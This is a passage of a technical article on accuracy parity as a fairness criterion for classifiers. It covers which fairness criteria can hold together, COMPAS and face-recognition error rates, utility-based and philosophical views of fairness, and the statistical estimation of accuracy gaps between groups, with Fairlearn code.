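When two groups have the same PPV and the same NPV, their accuracy is equal only if they also have equal shares of positive predictions or if PPV equals NPV. A group's base rate is s_g × PPV + (1 − s_g) × (1 − NPV), where s_g is its share of positive predictions, so groups with different base rates can't have equal shares. Accuracy parity then requires PPV = NPV. Suppose groups C and D each have 800 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 20%. A lender could approve 400 people in group C and 100 in group D, with 90% of its approvals and 90% of its refusals correct in both groups. Accuracy is then 90% in each group, but the lender approves 90% of the people in group C who would repay (360 of 400) and only 56% of those in group D (90 of 160).

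This combination also sets a minimum accuracy. Would-be defaulters make up 90% of the people the lender refuses in group D and 10% of those it approves, and their share of the whole group, 80%, has to lie between those two figures. A lender that does better than a coin toss can therefore equalise PPV, NPV and accuracy in groups C and D only if its accuracy is above 80%.

Predictive parity sits badly with equalised odds. By Bayes' rule,

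PPV_g = p_g × TPR_g / (p_g × TPR_g + (1 − p_g) × FPR_g),

so equal TPRs and FPRs give different PPVs when base rates differ. The lender with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 makes 60 loans in group C, of which 45 come back, and 42 in group D, of which 18 do. That is 75% against 43%. The exception is a lender that approves some applicants and never one who will default, since its PPV is 100% everywhere. If it refuses some people who would repay, its NPVs still differ.

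Zhao and colleagues state that accuracy parity and predictive parity can hold together, and they give COMPAS as the example, citing the Northpointe report. Berk's group read that report's "accuracy equity" as referring to the AUC, so COMPAS is weak evidence that the two can hold together. The lender with PPV, NPV and accuracy all at 90% shows that they can.

### Which criteria can hold together

In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) study which fairness criteria can be met together, whereas most theorems in this area show which ones conflict. The paper covers two groups, two possible outcomes and seven criteria: accuracy parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, equal negative predictive values, and treatment equality, which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group.

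Defrance and De Bie count a set of these criteria as possible only if it can hold for a range of base-rate pairs while the cells of both groups' confusion matrices can still vary. They use this definition to exclude special cases. When base rates are equal, for example, any set of the criteria can hold, because the two matrices can be identical. A perfect system also satisfies most of the criteria.

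All 21 pairs pass this test, including accuracy parity with each of the other six. Five of the 35 sets of three pass, and no set of four does. This pattern is less surprising when you count the unknowns. Once its base rate is given, a group's confusion matrix has two free numbers, so two groups have four. Each criterion adds one equation, so three criteria leave one number free, and a fourth would leave none unless it followed from the others.

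The identities above show what the five sets of three amount to when base rates differ.

| Criteria that can hold together | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates | TPR = TNR |
| Accuracy parity, predictive parity, equal NPVs | PPV = NPV |
| Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates | TPR = FPR |
| Equal opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | Any two of these imply the third |
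| Equal false positive rates, equal NPVs, treatment equality | Any two of these imply the third |

Defrance and De Bie solved the second of these numerically and concluded that solutions exist for many base rates but not all. With PPV = NPV, the set can hold for any two base rates strictly between 0 and 1, provided accuracy is high enough.

Demographic parity and accuracy parity can hold together, but no third criterion on the list can join them under this definition of "possible". The definition excludes some combinations that a lender might find acceptable. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each group and approves 25 from each. All 25 in group C repay, but only 10 of the 25 in group D do. The approval rates are equal, so demographic parity holds. Half of the creditworthy applicants in each group are approved, so equal opportunity holds too, and accuracy is 75% in both groups. This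 combination still doesn't count as possible because, with these base rates, all three criteria can hold only when the TPR is exactly 50%.

The definition also lets in something useless. The third row of the table combines demographic parity with equalised odds, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show what that means. Under equalised odds the shares of positive predictions differ by

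s_a − s_b = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR).

When base rates differ between groups, a system that satisfies equalised odds can approve equal shares of each group only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate. It then approves the same proportion of people who would default as of people who would repay, so its predictions carry no information about the outcome.

Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious bank that preselects mortgage applications. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, one third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, one tenth of whom would. The paper describes three classifiers but does not calculate their accuracy or PPV, which can be worked out from its counts. In each cell, the figure for experienced workers comes first.

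| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share preselected | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 30% / 30% |
| TPR | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| FPR | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 10% / 26% |
| PPV | 33% / 10% | 54% / 21% | 78% / 23% |
| Accuracy | 57% / 66% | 70% / 70% | 83% / 74% |

Classifier 1 is no better than a lottery that admits 30% of applicants. It satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, but it is 9 points more accurate for young workers because more of them would default and it rejects most applicants. Classifier 2 has a TPR and TNR of 70%, so it satisfies equalised odds and accuracy parity, but it does not satisfy demographic parity. Classifier 3 satisfies demographic parity by making fewer false positives among experienced workers. It is the most accurate of the three in both groups, but it satisfies neither equalised odds nor accuracy parity. A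 bank that chose a classifier by counting the criteria it satisfies would have no reason to prefer Classifier 3 to Classifier 1.

Defrance and De Bie suggest choosing among the sets of fairness measures partly by whether they change when the labels "positive" and "negative" are swapped. Accuracy parity, demographic parity and treatment equality stay the same, whereas equal opportunity becomes equal false positive rates. An auditor of accuracy parity can therefore ignore which outcome a dataset codes as positive. When one kind of error is much worse than the other, Defrance and De Bie suggest a set that does change with the labels.

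### Independence, separation and sufficiency

In a widely used textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort most group criteria into three families by the statistical relationship each family rules out.

- Independence means that the prediction is unrelated to the group. With two possible predictions this is demographic parity.
- Separation means that the prediction is unrelated to the group among people with the same outcome. This is equalised odds, and equal opportunity is a partial version of it.
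- Sufficiency means that the outcome is unrelated to the group among people with the same prediction. With two outcomes it requires equal PPVs and equal NPVs, so predictive parity is a partial version.

When base rates differ, any two of these criteria conflict, except in special cases such as the lottery or a perfect predictor. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett take it as established that separation and sufficiency conflict "except in trivial cases" and study what happens when both need to hold only approximately.

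Accuracy parity belongs to none of the three families. Grazioso and colleagues give it its own heading but deny that it is formally a distinct criterion. They argue that equal overall accuracy neither matches nor implies any of the other criteria, because it limits only the total share of errors and lets a system make different kinds of error in different groups. The two identities for accuracy show that neither separation nor sufficiency guarantees accuracy parity. Separation equalises the TPR and TNR but not the base rates that weight them, and sufficiency equalises the PPV and NPV but not the shares of positive predictions that weight those. Independence does not guarantee it either, as the example of the lender that refuses everyone shows.

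With more than two possible outcomes, the three families are slightly more compatible. Grazioso and colleagues prove that independence and separation can then both hold in a system with informative predictions, if the groups differ only in ways the system cannot detect. For example, suppose a lender predicts whether applicants will pay on time, pay late or default, but cannot tell late payers from defaulters. Among late payers and defaulters alike, it predicts "on time" for 10%, "late" for 60% and "default" for 30%. Among people who pay on time, it predicts "on time" for 80% and each of the other outcomes for 10%. In one group, 50% pay on time, 40% pay late and 10% default. In the other, the figures are 50%, 10% and 40%. The lender's predictions have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and for each actual outcome, so independence and separation hold. Its accuracy is 67% in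 the first group and 58% in the second, because it predicts "late" more often than "default" for people who don't pay on time, and more of those people are late payers in the first group. Grazioso and colleagues expect cases where both criteria hold in this way to be extremely rare in practice.

Their experiments show that the same predictions can produce very different results on these criteria. They turned the Adult data into a problem with three classes, combining income with education, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The accuracies for men and women differed by only 3.7 points. The shares of men and women predicted to belong to a given class differed by up to 32 points, and the rates at which men and women with the same true class received a given prediction differed by up to 33. Part of the contrast arises because each of the two larger figures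 is the largest of several gaps, while the accuracy figure is a single gap. When they merged the two low-income classes and rescored the same predictions, the accuracy gap grew to 12.5 points, because mistakes between those two classes no longer counted. Whether a system appears to satisfy accuracy parity can therefore depend on the number of outcome classes.

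## What equal accuracy says about how a group fares

Xu and colleagues call a group's accuracy its well-being. By that measure, groups A and B in the running example fare equally, although the lender's 20 mistakes are bad loans in group A and wrong refusals in group B. Whether the two groups really fare equally depends on how much a correct prediction benefits the person it concerns and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

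### When a correct prediction is a benefit

If we read accuracy as well-being, each person's utility (a number for how good the result is for them) is 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong, whoever gains from the error. This is reasonable for a patient who wants to know which of two illnesses they have, but it is a poor description of someone who hopes for one particular answer. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, give the example of a system that estimates incomes, which one organisation might use to assess credit risk and another to assess tax. An overestimate helps a loan applicant and hurts a taxpayer, but it lowers accuracy by the same amount in both cases.

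Accuracy parity can still be useful under a weaker assumption. In the notation of Baumann and colleagues, where the first subscript of a weight w is the decision and the second the outcome, a false negative costs a person c_FN = w₁₁ − w₀₁, the difference between what a correct decision would have given them and what they got. A false positive costs c_FP = w₀₀ − w₁₀. The average utility in a group with base rate p_g is then

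p_g × w₁₁ + (1 − p_g) × w₀₀ − c_FN × (share of false negatives) − c_FP × (share of false positives),

where both shares are shares of the whole group. The first two terms give the utility the group would have if every prediction were correct, and the last two give the harm that errors do. If both errors cost the same amount c, that harm is c times the group's error rate. Accuracy parity then equalises the harm from errors. It does not equalise how the groups fare overall, because the first two terms still depend on the base rate.

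A medical example from Baumann and colleagues shows the difference. A new drug cures a cancer, but some patients suffer side effects that need further burdensome treatment. The positive outcome is tolerating the drug. Baumann and colleagues measure each result over one year in disability-adjusted life years, where 1 is the loss of a year in full health. A patient who takes the drug and tolerates it loses nothing, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a patient who suffers the side effects loses 0.8. Each kind of mistake therefore adds a loss of 0.4, so two groups with equal accuracy suffer equally from the hospital's errors.

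Two groups with equal accuracy may still fare differently. Baumann and colleagues assume that minority patients suffer side effects more often because the clinical trials did not recruit a representative sample. Suppose half of the majority and a fifth of the minority tolerate the drug, and the hospital predicts every case correctly. Accuracy is 100% in both groups, but the average loss is 0.20 in the majority and 0.32 in the minority, since the drug suits fewer minority patients. Because every prediction is already correct, closing that gap would require some other change, perhaps a better drug.

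In lending, the harms of the two errors are harder to settle. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant who repays it, a refusal is worth 0, and a default harms the borrower by h. The average utility is (50 − 20h)/100 in group A and 30/100 in group B. If h is 0.5, group A is ahead by 0.40 to 0.30. If h is 2, group B is ahead by 0.30 to 0.10. The groups fare equally only when h is 1, where the two errors are equally bad for an applicant.

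### Errors that fall on different people

The main objection to accuracy parity is that it adds together errors that there is good reason to count separately. Berk and colleagues raise this objection and recommend weighting one kind of error more heavily where it is worse than the other. Their invented figures for a parole board show what a simple total can hide. The last row, overall accuracy, is calculated from their counts.

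| | Women | Men | Men, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail on parole, predicted to fail | 300 | 600 | 800 |
| Fail on parole, predicted to succeed | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Succeed, predicted to fail | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Succeed, predicted to succeed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 73% |

The first two columns satisfy both accuracy parity and equalised odds, since the tool is right about 60% of those who fail and 60% of those who succeed, among women and men alike. But for each false alarm (a person wrongly expected to fail), it misses one failure among women and two among men. Berk and colleagues read this ratio as an implicit weighting of the two errors, so a board that accepts two missed failures for each false alarm is treating a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed failure. The ratio differs for men only because Berk and colleagues doubled the number of men who fail,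 not because anyone chose to weigh the errors differently for them.

The third column restores the one-to-one ratio. It also makes predictions of success equally reliable for both sexes. They are wrong 40% of the time for each, whereas before they were wrong for 57% of the men predicted to succeed. The adjusted tool fails accuracy parity by 13 points, but someone who thinks the board should weigh the two errors the same way for everyone would still prefer it.

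Real figures for COMPAS, the American risk assessment tool, show a similar problem. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions put to them after arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's 2016 analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, combined medium and high into "higher risk" and checked who reoffended within two years. Its published counts give the following rates, with reoffending as the positive outcome.

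| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, scored low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, scored low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Dressel and Farid (2018) report the same rates in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. Their study is better known for comparing COMPAS with people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts that 400 online participants in the study, who read short descriptions of defendants, were right 62% of the time on average, against 65% for COMPAS.

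The accuracy gap between black and white defendants is about 3 percentage points, so an auditor who tolerated a gap of 5 would pass the tool. The false positive rates differ by 21 points and the false negative rates by 20, but in opposite directions, and they nearly cancel in overall accuracy. Out of every 100 black defendants, COMPAS wrongly scored 22 as higher risk and 14 as low risk. Out of every 100 white defendants, it wrongly scored 14 as higher risk and 19 as low risk. About 60% of the errors about black defendants counted against them, compared with 43% of the errors about white defendants.

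These counts depend on who comes to the attention of the police, so they are an imperfect record of who committed another crime, but they still show why ProPublica complained about the kind of error rather than the number of errors. *Bias in the Machine?* concludes that the dispute over COMPAS was about which conception of fairness should govern decisions about human liberty, and that no technical adjustment could resolve it. Accuracy parity is a weak candidate for that conception because it counts wrongly marking a defendant as dangerous the same as wrongly marking one as safe, though the two errors affect defendants very differently.

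### Where both errors cost about the same

Accuracy parity is easier to defend in tasks where nobody is hoping for a particular answer. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025), in *Fairly Accurate*, defend it for software that detects which demographic groups a social media post is about. Moderators need this because language that seems harmless can be hateful when it targets a particular group. A post may be about several groups or none, so the software makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each group. Gupta and colleagues argue that mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse, so a criterion for this task should weigh errors equally.

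They make the same argument about advertising medicines to patients with two different diseases. A misclassified patient misses the chance to learn about the right drug, whichever disease they have. Gupta and colleagues reject equalised odds for such tasks because it constrains each type of error separately, generally conflicts with accuracy parity when base rates differ, and can worsen performance for some groups.

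The argument works well for the medicines, where each patient belongs in one of two categories and both mistakes have the same consequence. It is less convincing for the posts, where confusing one group with another produces a false negative for the first group and a false positive for the second. The reverse confusion is equally bad, so the groups deserve equal weight, but it doesn't follow that, for any one group, missing a post is as bad as flagging one by mistake.

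The distinction matters because posts about a small group are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 posts are about a small group and 200 are about a larger one. Software that never detects the small group is still right about it in 980 posts. If the software finds 184 of the 200 posts about the larger group and wrongly flags 4 others, it is right about that group in 980 posts too. Accuracy parity holds exactly, but a moderation system that relied on this software would never check whether a post was hateful towards the small group. Gupta and colleagues note that missed toxic posts may raise a question of distributive justice, since moderation protects the people those posts target.

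In speech recognition, accuracy comes closer to measuring directly how a group fares, because a person who dictates a message wants every word right and no error benefits them. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 black and 42 white speakers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Averaged over the five systems, it was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Commercial systems have changed a great deal since then, so the figures are no guide to current products, but the measure suits the service because a group with more errors gets worse transcripts.

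A group's average accuracy doesn't show how its errors are distributed. Mistakes spread over every message are a nuisance, but the same number concentrated in a few messages can make those messages worthless. Koenecke and colleagues also counted the snippets of speech with a word error rate above 0.5, which they took to be unusable. These made up 23% of the snippets from black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

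Face recognition errors often affect different people, depending on the type of error and how the system is used. When someone unlocks a phone, a false rejection delays the owner and a false acceptance lets in a stranger. When the police search a database for a suspect, a false match can bring suspicion on an innocent person, and a missed match helps someone the police want to find. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office released a National Physical Laboratory test of the face-search tool in the Police National Database. The test included searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a low threshold for declaring a match, the tool returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. Among black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

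Accuracy on these searches is 99.96% for white subjects and 94.5% for black subjects, a gap of about 5 points. But the risk of a false match, which an innocent person has more reason to care about, differs by a factor of well over 100. If an auditor also included searches for people who were in the database, a group with more missed matches and fewer false ones could have the same overall accuracy as a group with the opposite pattern, much as in the COMPAS data. The fact that a task is "recognition" is therefore not enough to justify accuracy parity. The person being identified must also want to be recognised, and both kinds of error must harm them about equally.

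### Accuracy parity in theories of justice

Several frameworks restate fairness criteria in the terms of moral and political philosophy, which helps identify the assumptions in accuracy parity that a critic might reject.

Heidari and colleagues use equality of opportunity, the ideal that a person's prospects should depend on what they can fairly be held responsible for rather than on circumstances such as race or family background. Economists who formalise this ideal call everything a person is responsible for "effort", which may include talent and ambition. In the version they take from the philosopher John Rawls, Heidari and colleagues require that people with the same effort face the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances.

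To apply this to predictions, they give each person two utilities. The actual utility, a, is what the person gets from the prediction. The effort-based utility, d, is what the person should get on the basis of effort alone. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage or disadvantage that the system has given them, and people with equal effort should have equal prospects of it. Different choices of a and d then produce different criteria:

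| Criterion | Effort-based utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | The same for everyone | (Ŷ − Y)² |
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | Ŷ |
| Equalised odds | Y | Ŷ |

On this reading, using accuracy parity means treating nobody as accountable for their outcome. Many people would accept that for a disease, since patients are seldom responsible for being ill, but more would dispute it for loan repayment. Anyone who thinks applicants who would repay have earned better prospects has a reason to compare them separately from those who would default, as equalised odds does.

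The entry for accuracy parity also has the wrong sign. Heidari and colleagues assume that higher utilities are better, but (Ŷ − Y)² is higher for an error than for a correct prediction. This doesn't affect the test for equality, but determining which group is better off requires using 1 − (Ŷ − Y)².

A slip in a later guide shows how much the derivation's result depends on what counts as effort. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, repeat the derivation for accuracy parity but compare only people who share a true outcome. Their formula therefore requires equal accuracy among people with positive outcomes and, separately, among people with negative ones, which is equalised odds. When people with different true outcomes are treated as having different claims, the formula no longer compares each group's overall accuracy.

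The framework of Baumann and colleagues requires a measure of utility, a view of who has a claim, a choice of groups to compare, and a pattern that the distribution should follow. Accuracy parity requires equality, but the same measure of utility can be used with other patterns. Under maximin, which Rawls made prominent, the best system is the one with the highest accuracy for the worst-served group. Under sufficientarianism, every group must reach some minimum. Suppose a hospital can choose between a diagnostic tool that is 80% accurate in both groups and one that is 95% accurate in one group and 85% in the other. It would choose the first if it insisted on equality and the second if it followed maximin.

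Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, define a version of demographic parity that replaces the prediction with its benefit to the person, W. It requires W to reach some threshold τ for the same share of each group. If W is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and τ is 1, this is accuracy parity.

Blandin and Kash's own translation of overall accuracy equality is stricter. It sets two conditions, one for people who could have had a result good for both them and the decision-maker and did, and one for people who could not have had such a result and did not. In the lender's case, these are the correctly granted loans and the correct refusals. Group A has 50 and 30, and group B has 30 and 50, so the lender fails both conditions even though its accuracy is equal for the two groups. Blandin and Kash also write the conditions as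 shares of the whole population rather than of each group, so a difference in group size alone could violate them.

They also raise a more basic difficulty, that a decision can make its own prediction come true. They adapt an example by Imai and Jiang in which a judge detains prisoners who are predicted to reoffend. Some "backlash" prisoners will reoffend only if detained, and some "preventable" ones only if released. Any prediction about a backlash prisoner therefore turns out to be correct, and any prediction about a preventable one turns out to be wrong. With 500 prisoners in each group, accuracy is 68% for the minority and 56% for the majority, but the judge releases only 44% of the minority and 56% of the majority. If all the prisoners would rather go free, the minority fares worse even though its higher accuracy counts as higher "well-being".

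Pichler and colleagues go furthest in letting the user define what is good for a person. Their "happiness" function can depend on the prediction, the true outcome, the group and any other recorded information, and they call a system fair if average happiness in two groups differs by no more than a chosen amount. They prove that this criterion becomes equal accuracy when happiness is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy parity is one of many possible settings, so anyone who chooses it needs a reason.

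Accuracy parity counts a correct decision about a small loan and a correct decision about a large one as equal benefits, as artificial loan data from Pichler and colleagues show. In these data, applicants ask for about $500,000, and the bank approves about half of them. Women ask for $50,000 more than men in the same financial position, but the extra sum does not affect their chance of approval. Equalising accuracy left the difference in average funding between men and women unchanged, and equalised odds widened it, to $25,384 when the criterion was fully met. When Pichler and colleagues defined happiness as the amount lent, they could eliminate the difference while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. That does not settle whether the difference should be eliminated, since the women received more because they asked for more, and larger loans bring larger debts.

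The same error can also harm one person more than another. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, object that parity measures count how many people a system selects and rejects but leave out what this does to their lives. They use a family of formulas from welfare economics that give more weight to gains for people who have less. One of these formulas adds up the logarithms of everyone's utility. Under it, a gain of 1 raises welfare by 0.69 for someone who starts with 1 and by 0.29 for someone who starts with 3, so wrongly refusing the poorer person does more than twice the damage. They find that their approach supports demographic parity or equalised odds under some conditions but often requires departing from both. They do not examine accuracy parity, but their objection applies to it as well, because equal shares of wrong refusals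 will not do equal harm if one group is much poorer than another.

### Can a fair predictor have unequal error rates?

All these frameworks treat unequal accuracy as at least possibly unfair. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a predictor can be perfectly fair and still make more mistakes about one group than another. In the paper's thought experiment, each person holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is in one of two rooms. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence about each coin.

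Suppose the first room has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while the second has 10 coins with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. On average, 10 of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. If the coins land in the proportions given by their labels, the predictor gets 9 + 7 = 16 coins right in the first room and 6 + 6 = 12 in the second, for accuracies of 80% and 60%. Its false positive and false negative rates also differ between the rooms.

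The coins in the second room are simply harder to predict, so Hedden sees nothing unfair in this predictor and concludes that equal error rates, overall or of either kind, are not necessary for fairness. Hedden rejects every statistical criterion the article considers except calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that 60% of the people with a score of 60% have a positive outcome in every group.

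Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden in *People Are Not Coins*. Hedden's predictor knows each coin's individual chance, whereas almost every real system predicts what a person will do from data about similar people. Viganò and colleagues consider this difference morally important because a person judged by other people's records has a complaint that someone judged by their own coin's label does not. They conclude that a fairness criterion can be necessary for predictions based on similar people even if it is unnecessary when the predictor knows each individual's own chance.

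The reply weakens Hedden's argument as a defence of real systems. A bank has no label giving an applicant's true chance of repaying, and it may predict one group less accurately because it collected less data about that group or chose variables that work better for another. An accuracy gap is a reason to look for such causes. But Hedden's case shows that a gap can exist without them, so a gap alone does not prove that anyone designed or used a predictor unfairly.

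The coin-holders in the thought experiment have nothing at stake in the forecast. Suppose instead that everyone received $100 for a correct prediction. The average payment would be $80 in the first room and $60 in the second. The predictor would be as fair as before, but people in the second room would get less from it through no fault of their own. Someone who cares about how groups fare could think these people were owed something, without accusing the predictor of bias. Accuracy parity is more plausible as a standard for distributing a service's benefits than as a test of whether a predictor treats people impartially.

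### Choosing a criterion by the cost of errors

A user can apply these arguments by first writing down, for each kind of error, whom it harms and roughly how much. That may be the person the prediction is about, the decision-maker or a third party, such as the victim of a later crime. Only relative harm matters, so a rough estimate that one error is about twice as bad as another is enough. The user should also ask whether the same error does more harm in one group than in another. Different answers favour different criteria.

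- Accuracy parity fits if both errors fall on the subject of the prediction and cost about the same, in every group. Dictation is a good example, as is sorting patients between two equally serious diseases.
- Equalised odds fits if people with different outcomes have separate claims, or if the user cannot defend any exchange rate between the two errors. If only wrongly withholding a benefit matters, equal opportunity is enough.
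- A cost-weighted ratio fits if the errors differ in cost but the user can defend an estimate of how much.

The weighted ratio divides the total cost of the errors about a group by the size of the group:

(c_FN × false negatives + c_FP × false positives) / members of the group.

With both costs set to 1 it is the ordinary error rate. If costs differ between groups, each group can have its own c_FN and c_FP. The COMPAS counts give these results for several choices:

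| Cost of wrongly scoring someone low risk | Cost of wrongly scoring someone higher risk | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The first row counts only harm to defendants, since a low score does a defendant no harm. By that count, Black defendants bear about one and a half times as much harm per person as white defendants. The difference shrinks as missing a reoffender is given more weight, and it disappears when that error counts about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. Anyone who calls COMPAS equally good for both groups on this measure has to accept roughly that weighting and explain why a harm that falls mainly on victims should count in a measure of how defendants fare.

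## Estimating group accuracy from data

An auditor usually has only a sample of a group's members, and accuracy in a sample differs from the group's true accuracy by chance. Calculating accuracy takes a few lines of code, but choosing the data and judging how much of an observed gap between groups could be due to chance are harder.

### The procedure

1. Fix the population, such as everyone who applies to a lender in a given year, and draw a random sample from it.
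2. Fix the outcome, including its categories and any time limit, such as repayment in full within three years. Outcomes that nobody observes, like those of refused applicants, need separate methods.
3. Fix the groups.
4. Obtain predictions for people whose records the developer did not use to train the system.
5. For each group, count the correct predictions and the members, and divide.
6. Subtract the lowest group accuracy from the highest, and calculate the uncertainty of the result.

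The auditor should choose the population, the outcome and the groups before looking at any results, because someone who tries several groupings can report whichever gap suits them. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that an auditor can also hide a real bias by picking the most favourable metric, so they ask auditors to report every metric they tested.

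Training records are unsuitable for estimating group accuracy because a system partly memorises them. Its accuracy on them is higher than its accuracy on new records, and the difference may vary by group. The problem is worse if the developer has trained the system to reduce gaps between groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes "fairness overfitting", in which a model learns to cancel out chance differences between small groups in the training data. The gap then looks small on those records even if it is large in the population.

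Fairlearn is an open-source Python library for measuring fairness. The *Common fairness metrics* page of its user guide covers demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity, but the library's `MetricFrame` class can apply other metrics to each group, including accuracy. The code below assumes that `y_true`, `y_pred` and `sf_data` hold the outcome, prediction and group for each of the 18 people in the guide's example data.

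```python
from fairlearn.metrics import MetricFrame, count
from sklearn.metrics import accuracy_score

result = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"accuracy": accuracy_score, "members": count},
    y_true=y_true,
    y_pred=y_pred,
    sensitive_features=sf_data,
)
print(result.by_group)
print(result.difference()["accuracy"])
```

The first `print` shows each group's accuracy and size, and the second shows the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

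| Group | Members | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| b | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| c | 8 | 3 | 38% |

The gap of 42 percentage points means very little, because one more correct prediction in group a would double that group's accuracy and cut the gap to 29 points.

### The uncertainty of a gap

Suppose a system is right about 900 of 1,000 people in one group and 85 of 100 in another, a gap of 5 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give it for a group's accuracy as

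√(a(1 − a)/n),

where a is the accuracy and n the number of members. That is 0.95 points for the larger group and 3.57 for the smaller. For the difference between two independent groups, square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives 3.69 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it is 5 ± 7.2, or from about −2 to 12 points. (If an auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.) These data are compatible with equal accuracy, and also with the smaller group being 12 points worse off.

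The smaller group contributes nearly all of this uncertainty. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 85% and the larger group at 1,000 people.

| Members of the smaller group | Margin either side of the 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 25 | 14.1 points |
| 100 | 7.2 points |
| 230 | 5.0 points |
| 560 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points |

About 230 people in the smaller group bring the margin down to 5 points, but that is not enough to detect a true gap of 5 points reliably. In about half of all samples, the observed gap would be smaller than 5 points and the interval would include zero. For an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, the smaller group needs about 560 people. Adding people to the larger group hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin from 7.2 points to 7.0. Pooling data from several periods can enlarge a small group, provided its accuracy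 has not changed over those periods.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but repeated records of the same person usually are not. A speech recogniser that mistranscribes someone once is likely to do so again. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses 4,282 recorded speech snippets from only 105 speakers. Treating each snippet as a separate person would make the interval much too narrow. An auditor can avoid this by resampling whole speakers, with all their snippets, to see how much the result varies.

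The formula also fails for small groups with extreme results. If all ten predictions about a group are correct, a(1 − a) is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten people are too few to establish perfect accuracy. Ferrara and colleagues use a test that compares one group with everyone else. It applies the ordinary formula only if each of four counts is at least 30, and otherwise switches to another method. They developed the test for demographic parity, where the counts are positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. They tried it only on demographic parity and equal opportunity, but they show that it extends to any metric based on the confusion matrix. For accuracy, the four counts are correct and incorrect predictions inside and outside the group.

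When a count is below 30, the test uses a Bayesian method. It first treats every possible division of the population among the four cells as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the observed counts. A computer draws many divisions from the updated distribution, calculates the difference between the groups for each, and reports the middle 95% of these differences. With ten correct predictions out of ten, the method puts a group's accuracy between 72% and 99.8%. In the example of 900 out of 1,000 and 85 out of 100, the Bayesian method applies because the smaller group has 15 errors. It gives an interval of about −1 to 13 points for the gap, close to the ordinary interval.

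Some groups are too small for even the most extreme result to be conclusive. Ferrara and colleagues calculate this limit for demographic parity, and the same arithmetic works for accuracy. If 90% of predictions in a large population are correct, a group needs at least 35 members, all predicted correctly, before the test can show that the system is more accurate for them than for everyone else. Lower accuracy is easier to show, since three errors among ten members are enough.

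A common alternative ignores the uncertainty and flags any gap above a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues compared this with their test by splitting the COMPAS and Adult data into training and test sets at random 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a 10-point threshold for demographic parity flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. In the Adult data, the threshold missed a difference in a large group that was below 10 points but too consistent to be due to chance. An interval shows whether a gap is likely to be real, but the system's users must still decide how large a real gap is tolerable.

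### Gaps that chance produces among many groups

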